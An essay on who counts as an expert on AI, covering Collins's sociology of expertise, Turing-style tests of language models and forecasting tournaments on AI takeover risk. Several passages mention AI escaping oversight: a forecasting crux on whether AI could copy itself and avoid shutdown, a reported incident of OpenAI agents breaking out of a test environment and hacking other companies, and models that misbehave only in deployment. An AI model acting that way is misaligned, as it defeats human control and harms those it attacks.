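Newspapers and governments have usually asked for much less than interactional expertise. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed warnings by prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018 that AI threatened human existence. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk were probably the most famous of these people. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because they had undoubted expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos traced the influence of their statements on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, found an overall absence of AI experts from the debate, and recommended bringing them in.

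For a doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. These specialists had little part in the public debate. They acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is. They complained that hype could harm their research, because people came to expect or fear more than the researchers could deliver. Many also admitted contributing to the hype, because they often had to exaggerate a little to get funding.

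Galanos's finding about absent experts no longer holds. Hinton and Bengio have warned of catastrophe since 2023, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter in 2026, and Christiano helped to invent a method that those companies use. Even in the earlier years experts were absent only "overall", since Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, co-wrote Hawking's newspaper article in 2014. In the thesis, signed in February 2022, Galanos also describes governments as treating AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old dream of replicating intelligence. That description was soon out of date, since Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park less than two years later.

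Some specialists now share Hawking's worry, so nobody can dismiss it any more on the ground that only outsiders have it. Their agreement doesn't show that Hawking knew much about AI. He may have been right by luck, or he and the specialists may all be wrong.

Galanos's term is still useful because expertise can also expand in the other direction. A machine learning researcher who predicts what the Chinese government will do about AI is in much the same position as a physicist who predicts what AI will do. An audience may believe either of them just as readily, for the poor reason that they are brilliant at something else.

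### Collins's own record on AI

Collins has written about AI since at least 1990, so his record is a fair test of what a sociologist can contribute. In 2018 Collins, in *Artifictional Intelligence*, argued against what he saw as a surrender to computers. Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers* quotes the book's two main predictions:

1. Before a computer can speak a human language fluently, get through a demanding Turing test and match human intelligence, it will have to be fully embedded in ordinary human society.
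2. Incremental progress with current techniques will not embed a computer in society in this way.

His reason was that intelligence belongs to societies. On this view, a brain mostly draws on what the people around it know, so a copy of a brain would still lack nearly everything. In BCS's *Artifictional Intelligence*, an interview about the book, he did not expect a computer to pass a good enough Turing test in 2029. The British Psychological Society's *Computer says* reviewed the book critically but still found his argument persuasive that human-like AI was distant.

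In *Large language models pass the Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), American judges each held two short typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. The rate was 56% for LLaMa-3.1 with the same instructions and 21% for GPT-4o without them, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

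Read strictly, the first prediction has not been refuted, because it joins three achievements together and a computer that has only one or two of them does not count against it. Collins can also say that a short chat with a stranger is not a severe test. But on this reading it is hardly a prediction about fluency, since a fluent computer can't refute it. Most readers in 2018 would have understood him to mean that neural networks, made bigger and fed more text, would not soon learn to converse like a person, and that turned out to be wrong.

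Collins has conceded much of this. In his 2024 paper he acknowledges "startling improvements" in language and says the new systems embed themselves in human language in a much more human-like way than the old ones. He also now allows that future models might acquire something equivalent to a childhood. But in the same year he and two co-authors wrote that unspoken social understandings make properly designed Turing tests hard for computers to pass.

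In the 2024 paper, Collins shifts the objection from fluency to truth. Children first learn language in a family, where a rattle is called a rattle every time, and he speculates that this is how they get the idea that some statements are true. Language models have no such stage and learn from the start from the internet, where every opinion is available. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people.

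This explanation of why models make things up is interesting and testable. If a missing childhood is the main cause, later training should not help much. So if companies can make fabrication rare just by training models to admit ignorance, childhood matters less than Collins thinks.

By his own criteria, he probably did not have interactional expertise in machine learning when he wrote the paper. He had discussed neural networks with Hinton for the 2018 book, but he relied on popular explainers, one of them on a software company's blog, for his account of how ChatGPT works. He says that his argument does not depend on the details, but some of it did. He found it strange and "almost certainly revealing" that ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021 and that it forgot each conversation, but these were product features, and ChatGPT's makers soon changed both.

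Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, makes a different complaint, that Collins's book leaves out AI's effects on society. Collins wanted AI research to be more like gravitational-wave physics, with its narrow focus on big discoveries, and Baum calls this bad advice for a field with such large social effects. It is odd that Collins neglected these effects, on which other sociologists have contributory expertise, but wrote at length about what machines would be able to do, where Baum rightly calls him an outsider.

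It would be unfair to conclude that sociologists should keep quiet about AI. The machine learning researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey knew far more about the technology than Collins, and they also expected several achievements to come much later than they did. Collins makes a similar excuse for Dreyfus's prediction that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. He says the success of brute calculation surprised everyone, so Dreyfus was not as wrong as he looks. That may be so, but a critic who excuses every failed prediction this way can't learn from any of them.

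### What the game measures when machines can play

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen (2026) expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because Finnish makes up little of the text on which companies train models and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In an earlier imitation game, even Somali immigrants' children who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports a game in which 36 judges in Finland tried to distinguish another participant from ChatGPT 5.2. They could ask anything, with no time limit. Of the judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The difference between correct and wrong choices, divided by the number of judges, was 0.03.

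The researchers decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges did not do significantly better than chance. That is a generous rule in a small study. With 36 judges, the result is compatible with a true ratio of about 0.36, or two right guesses for each wrong one. But the judges also assessed 178 single answers, with a ratio of −0.02, so they were probably not much better than chance.

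The judges often failed because many of them assumed that a machine would write correct, formal Finnish, and took slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human. They gave colloquial language as their reason in 23 assessments, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. They did better when they relied on what they knew of language models' weaknesses, with a ratio of 0.29. In games between people, language had been the best clue. The Finnish game therefore measured the judges' ideas about AI as well as the model's Finnish.

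Specialist groups may be harder to fool. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) had rock climbers question ChatGPT-4. It passed in several areas of climbing talk but failed on bodily experience, such as fear. This result may favour Dreyfus, but the lack of a climber's body can't be the whole explanation, because blind people can talk convincingly about sight. ChatGPT-4 was also an old model by 2025. In *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, Segersven and Mannila describe a programmer who picked out the human colleague partly because the machine's answer read like a list, a stylistic clue that someone who knew nothing about programming could have used.

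Physics is a harder test. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) put eleven fairly basic questions to ChatGPT 5.1, and two physicists marked its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. Collins also set traps, asking a group of models to write a paper on LIGO's supposed detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10. No neutron star can be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and the signal from such a large black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. One or two models noticed the first problem and none noticed the second. The prompt told them to write a paper rather than check one, and newer models may do better, but a gravitational-wave physicist given that request would surely have questioned it.

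Collins and Evans wrote that passing the test in 2006 showed Collins had interactional expertise, to the extent that the test was reasonable. If a model learned to avoid the traps and passed the same test, they would have to grant it the same expertise or explain why the same answers count for less when a machine gives them. Collins and colleagues suggest one explanation, that scientists learn whom to trust by meeting one another, which a model has never done.

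One can defend this without special pleading. A person who answers like a physicist has almost certainly spent years with physicists and learned much else from them, including who is careless and which papers nobody reads. The person's answers are therefore evidence of this wider knowledge. A model may arrive at the same answers in another way, so its answers are weaker evidence. But then a better test is to ask about the wider knowledge directly. One could show a model Weber's 1996 paper and ask what physicists thought of it, though the answer might already be in its training data, because Collins has told the story in print so many times.

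The main experiment by Collins and colleagues does not show whether ChatGPT can recognise fringe science. They uploaded ten fringe physics papers on each of two topics to customised versions of ChatGPT, and told the models to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. The models' marks fell to between 0 and 2. Such answers are a danger to readers, who would see only fluent prose. But a competent physicist could follow the same instructions and produce the same nonsense. To test for recognition, one would have to give the models the papers without the instructions.

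Other researchers doubt that tacit knowledge is out of reach for machines. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, as implicit rules that affect what a system does. This is a weaker notion than Collins's, which involves membership of a group. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports experiments in which models inferred from experts' decisions what the experts could not put into words, then passed it on to novices. If this works widely, people will be able to learn from a written description some of what Collins learned over years of lunches with physicists.

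A test of social scientists' interactional expertise in machine learning now has to take place in person, under supervision. Collins answered his questions by email, and anyone who did that today could paste them into a language model and score well without ever having met a physicist.

### Whether AI researchers have learned social science

The same test can be applied to scientists. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) argues that science often needs knowledge from people outside it, but can rarely bring them all in as members. Scientists should instead acquire interactional expertise in the outsiders' fields, and regard this as part of their job. Toxicologists, for instance, should learn enough about farm work to know how people really spray a herbicide. Collins et al. point out that much of social life already works this way, as when criminologists learn about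 crime without being criminals.

They focus mainly on outsiders whose knowledge comes from experience, but they also apply the idea to relations between sciences. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of a takeover has to make assumptions about how companies, armies and voters will behave. *Virtual diversity* implies that the researcher should be able to discuss those assumptions with the people who study that behavior, about as competently as Collins discussed noise with Barish.

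There is almost no direct evidence on whether they can. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' forecasts for when AI would master every task and when it would master every occupation were 69 years apart. This suggests that many had no settled view of how a technology gets from the laboratory into people's jobs, though the gap may only show how much answers depend on wording. Employees of AI companies have valuable first-hand knowledge of how their managers react to competition, but only at a few unusual firms over a few unusual years.

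Collins and Evans hold that when two groups combine their knowledge, only one of them has to learn the other's language. For AI, there is a good argument that it should be the AI researchers. Few social scientists can spend years inside a company that keeps its best models secret, whereas nothing stops an engineer from talking to specialists in arms control. AI researchers also publish the estimates that cover both fields. However, Collins needed about ten years of close contact, and no engineer will take ten years off. Collins and colleagues describe a less demanding arrangement, in which one or two ambassadors immerse themselves in the other group's talk and report back. A company could also hire social scientists, but they would then depend on it for their salaries.

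A test would cost little. A specialist in arms control could write eight questions on, say, how governments verify that a rival has kept a promise to stop building something. The questions could go to three such specialists, three AI researchers who often speak about international agreements and three who never do. All nine would answer in a supervised room, and other specialists would mark the answers blind. If the AI researchers who speak about agreements scored close to the specialists, legislators would have a reason to listen to them on both subjects. If they scored like the astronomers in 2015, they could still say how fast models are improving, but they would have to get the rest of a takeover estimate from someone else.

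## Forecasters and whether accuracy makes an expert

Forecasters make numerical predictions about both what AI models will be able to do and how companies and governments will respond, although few of them train models or negotiate treaties. Their credential is a record of earlier predictions that have been scored for accuracy. Collins and Evans designed their theory so that an expert can be wrong, so it is unclear how it applies to people who ask to be heard because their predictions are more accurate.

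### Two ideas of what an expert is

Collins contrasts his own definition of an expert, a socialised member of a specialist group, with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's, which is based on having true and justified beliefs. Collins objects that anyone who uses a definition like Goldman's has to separate the real experts from the pretenders before studying them, but in a live dispute the experts are still arguing about who the real experts are.

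Tetlock, the psychologist who compared Cold War analysts, got round the timing problem by recording people's predictions and waiting to see which came true, so nobody had to decide in advance who was right. His results reflected badly on credentialed experts. *Making better economic forecasts*, by the Australian think tank CEDA, summarises them as showing that even at their best, experts added only marginally to accuracy. Other people did better. According to the Institute for Progress, the very best forecasters predict more skilfully than others on arbitrary topics, even when they start with little knowledge of them. Tetlock's tradition counts that skill as expertise, but on Collins's definition someone new to a topic can hardly be an expert in it, however accurate their forecasts.

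Language models show how the two definitions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters on real events. The statistician Nate Silver expected models to match the top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. If Cowen is right, anyone who judges expertise by accuracy will soon have to call a language model an expert, but Collins could still question whether it had joined a community of experts.

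### Seven economists and one recession

Robert Evans, Collins's co-author, began his career by studying economic forecasters. On 16 September 1992 currency traders forced Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, an agreement to keep exchange rates within fixed bands. The Treasury had forecast badly, and most British economists had supported the policy that collapsed. The government then appointed seven outside forecasters, known as the Seven Wise Men, to advise it in public. Evans saw the panel as a chance to watch experts disagree, and he interviewed its members after their meetings (Evans 1999, *Economic Models and Policy Advice*).

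At the first meeting, in February 1993, the forecasters' predictions of that year's growth ranged from 0.2% to 2.0%. Most believed in hysteresis, the idea that a recession leaves some people out of work for so long that they can no longer compete for jobs. If so, inflation would pick up once unemployment fell to between 2 and 2.5 million. Patrick Minford thought that hysteresis did not exist, that bad monetary policy had caused the unemployment, and that unemployment could safely fall to a million or lower.

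Both models fitted the data. The economists needed the right model to find out whether hysteresis existed, but they couldn't tell which model was right without knowing whether hysteresis existed. This is the experimenter's regress again, this time in economic modelling. By the end of 1993 the year's figures were in, but no panel member saw a need to change his view of the prospects for growth or make major revisions to his model.

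Collins's definition works well here because all seven men qualify as experts under it, so Evans could study them without first deciding which of them was right. He could also see policy disagreements that a contest for accuracy would have hidden. The economists who believed in hysteresis wanted the state to retrain the long-term unemployed, while Minford wanted to cut benefits so that work paid better. A chancellor who simply hired the man with the best forecasting record would also have adopted his social policy, perhaps without noticing.

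But the definition did not help the chancellor choose. Evans himself writes of a "chronic need" for a way to weight the rival forecasts. Two years earlier, in *Soothsaying or Science*, Evans (1997) had argued that economic models can produce forecasts only when forecasters add their own skill and judgement. If judgement matters that much, some forecasters may have more of it than others. Since all seven belonged to the profession, membership can't show which ones do, but a record of results might.

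Forecasters' track records are hard to judge in economics. By 2001 official unemployment had fallen below a million while inflation stayed low, which looks like a victory for Minford. But by then a new government had introduced training programmes for the long-term unemployed, much as his opponents had advised. Both sides could claim the result, as one would expect in a reflexive historical science.

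### How to score a forecast

The commonest measure is the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's record is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25, so a worse average than that is a bad sign. The squaring makes honesty the best policy, because a person who really believes 70% can expect a worse score from saying anything else.

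The score separates forecasters well on questions such as who will win an election, but hardly at all on rare events. If one forecaster gives an AI takeover a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and no takeover happens, their scores on that question are 0.0001 and practically zero. That difference is negligible once averaged with their scores on everyday questions, even though the two forecasters have given a government very different estimates of the risk.

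A second problem is how far ahead people are forecasting. Superforecasters earned the title on questions whose answers were known within about two years, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody can yet do that with forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead tried rewarding people for predicting what other participants will say, which has worked in some settings, such as questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Collins would expect a socialised member of a group to know what their colleagues think. Tetlock's tradition therefore relies on something close to Collins's definition when nobody can check accuracy.

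### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to forecast human extinction ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related fields joined superforecasters in predicting disasters up to 2100 and dozens of shorter-run events. The organisers, who included Tetlock, paid participants for persuading others. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

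The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, since a quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This counts somewhat against the worried group, but the same pattern of forecasts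 would appear if AI really were going to be harmless for years and then dangerous.

The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute thought this would affect practised forecasters less. That is likely, but an effect far smaller than a millionfold could still matter.

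### What the short-run questions showed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

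Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about extinction. Skill at short-range forecasting may have no bearing on long-range forecasting, but the test was also weak. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were so close in accuracy that there was little difference in skill to correlate with their views.

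Both groups' forecasts about AI were too cautious. The first three rows below concern benchmarks, which are fixed tests for AI models. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
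| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each group were a single forecaster, the superforecasters would have a Brier score of 0.95 on the Olympiad question and the specialists would have 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

The specialists did better on all four, which suggests that knowing a field helps, but their forecasts about green technology make that conclusion risky. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress, which happened to be correct in AI.

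### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. This length is the model's time horizon. According to the Institute, the best time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

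The experts on the panel expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon of three hours in May would reach eight hours by October. This is only an extrapolation, since METR's November figures come from new and harder tasks, and its headline figure of up to 27 hours is for tasks that models complete half the time. It would still be surprising if reaching eight hours took until 2030.

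AI progressed even faster in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. This doesn't refute the experts, who thought such a result more likely than not, but they are unlikely to have put much of that 60% on the first year or so. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 had also expected slower progress in mathematics.

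Over nine months, both groups of panellists raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median date for AI that outperforms professionals was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but these dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent gave an 80% chance. The experts' forecasts therefore imply only about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

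All these errors are in the same direction, so a legislator has good reason to move the panel's dates for new abilities earlier. The legislator has less reason to raise the panel's estimate of the probability of a takeover by a similar amount, because people who disagree about takeover mostly agree about abilities.

### Eight weeks of argument

The evidence for this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which describes a smaller project from April and May 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and holding video calls. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

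The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the project, which was that politicians and ordinary people had begun to take AI risk more seriously once GPT-4 was out.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Expectations about technology do not explain it either, since sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The two sides disagreed about what would follow from this. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two sides gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next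 thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even this was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The remaining 95% came from differences of outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fate of large mammals wherever humans arrived. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. It would be worth asking the same people again, now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked other companies.

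Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They trace long-range predictions about AI to beliefs about how history and technology develop, such as whether progress always accelerates, and argue that knowing how AI works does not make anyone an expert on those subjects. Training in forecasting doesn't either. Some historians might have a better claim to that expertise, though they also disagree with one another.

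### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a harsher conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify itself to them, and they go through the possible justifications for these numbers to argue that nobody can justify them.

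1. **Past cases.** An insurer predicts car accidents from earlier accidents. AI takeover has no comparable past cases. The extinction of animals and the industrial revolution tell us little about whether people will lose control of AI.
2. **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids that nobody has seen strike, because they know how the size of asteroids relates to their frequency. No such theory covers AI companies and governments.
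3. **Track record.** A good record on elections would not make us believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. And records barely register whether someone exaggerates small risks.

To support the last point, they imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which one was better.

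The trillion is misleading because it comes from giving the two forecasters different questions, so that luck outweighs a tiny difference in skill. On the same questions most of the luck cancels, and similar arithmetic gives a number below a hundred thousand. Asking only about unlikely events works much better. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that person has probably been exaggerating, because with true chances of 1% this would happen only about one time in twenty. A habit of inflating small risks is therefore detectable. The objection about aliens still stands, and it is the better one. A forecaster could be well calibrated on 300 unlikely events and have no insight into AI.

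titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes the first point more concrete. One can extrapolate from small terrorist attacks to large ones, but a trend line through the few deaths that AI has caused would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who had worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and then joined the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts. She points out that everybody predicts the future, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that a number at least makes their meaning clear. With numbers, others can also see when forecasters change their minds. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded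 on 24 February, about two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not. This example supports forecasting, but troops have gathered at borders many times in history, so the forecasters had precedents to draw on.

The best reply came from Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and Englander asked whether uncertainty counts against their position too. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that a policy raises it, and a government has no more reason to assume that the risk is tiny than that it is large. Englander agreed that policies should make sense across a range of estimates, but wanted the range to include high ones.

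Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to their principle that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but it is equally respectable to hold that companies carry the burden when they impose a risk on everybody else. Technical expertise in forecasting does not qualify anyone to choose between the two.

A government also doesn't always need a precise number. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly treats even a 1% chance within a decade as enough for precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss justifies anything. Their warning would apply to a chance of one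 in a billion, but the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 800, and people buy insurance against smaller chances than that.

They are right, though, that a single figure makes a guess look like a measurement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. If you had to name a probability of rolling a star, you might say one in three. Lohn would similarly ask AI experts how much of their judgement rests on evidence for a catastrophe, how much on evidence against, and how much is ignorance. An estimate of 25% might stand for 25% evidence in favour and 75% against, or for 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A minister should treat the first estimate as a finding, but should respond to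 the second by funding research.

### What forecasters are experts in

Forecasting short-run events is a specialism, and the best forecasters have contributory expertise in it. They use methods that other people don't know, such as looking for comparable past cases and revising estimates in small steps, and they outperformed the public in the 2022 tournament, which shows that not everyone can do it. Several of them lost to a trend line, which is a reason to be modest about the skill but doesn't disqualify them as experts, just as it wouldn't disqualify an economist.

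When the same forecasters estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, they are using referred expertise. They are applying experience with questions about the next two years to a question about the next eighty, much as the high-energy physicists applied theirs to gravitational waves. Some of that experience should carry over, such as the habit of asking how often confident predictions of disaster have come true, but some may mislead them. For example, assuming that the world changes slowly gives the right answer to most short-run questions, and would keep doing so until the assumption failed badly.

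Few generalist superforecasters are likely to have interactional expertise in AI. Eighty hours of reading and discussion is a serious effort, but Collins needed years to acquire his. Still, the sceptics in the 2023 project could state the worried side's case well, which takes more than the discrimination of an ordinary newspaper reader. It is unclear how much more they have, because nobody has tested them against AI researchers in an imitation game. On technical matters, forecasters probably depend largely on discrimination, and they may be unusually good at it because they lose points when they pick the wrong specialists, while most people who make that mistake never find out.

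A smaller group makes AI forecasting its main work. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight such specialists and ten superforecasters. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's time horizons in a model of when AI will replace human programmers, and its forecasters publish revisions as new evidence arrives. These specialists have methods, data and critics, so they look like the beginning of a core-set for questions about the speed of AI progress, though they are not yet one for questions about control.

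### Whether a track record can help to choose experts

Collins has a good reason for leaving accuracy out of the definition of an expert, but it doesn't apply to track records, which cover only settled disputes. Using a track record to choose between two advisers is no more circular than asking whether a witness has lied before. Collins and Evans already count past reliability as part of discrimination, and a forecasting score is a more careful measure of it, with failures recorded as well as successes.

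A track record can help to choose among experts, although it can't define them. Dayton Miller remained an expert despite his error about the ether, as did the forecasters despite theirs about the Olympiad. But a record is informative only about questions similar to those it was earned on, and only if it covers enough of them. It should also beat the trend line, since otherwise the legislator could use the trend line instead. These conditions can be met for forecasts of how capable models will be next year, and the results so far favour people who expected rapid progress. There is no track record for predicting whether AI will take control of a society, and there may never be one.

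The steps in between are more promising. We can find out within a year or two whether a company delays a release after an alarming test, whether a government enforces a reporting law, and whether a model that behaved well in testing misbehaves in use. Machine learning researchers, safety researchers, social scientists and forecasters could all answer a few hundred such questions, and somebody could publish the scores by group and type of question. A person who had repeatedly and wrongly predicted that companies would stop would then have a harder time reassuring a legislator that they will stop when it matters.
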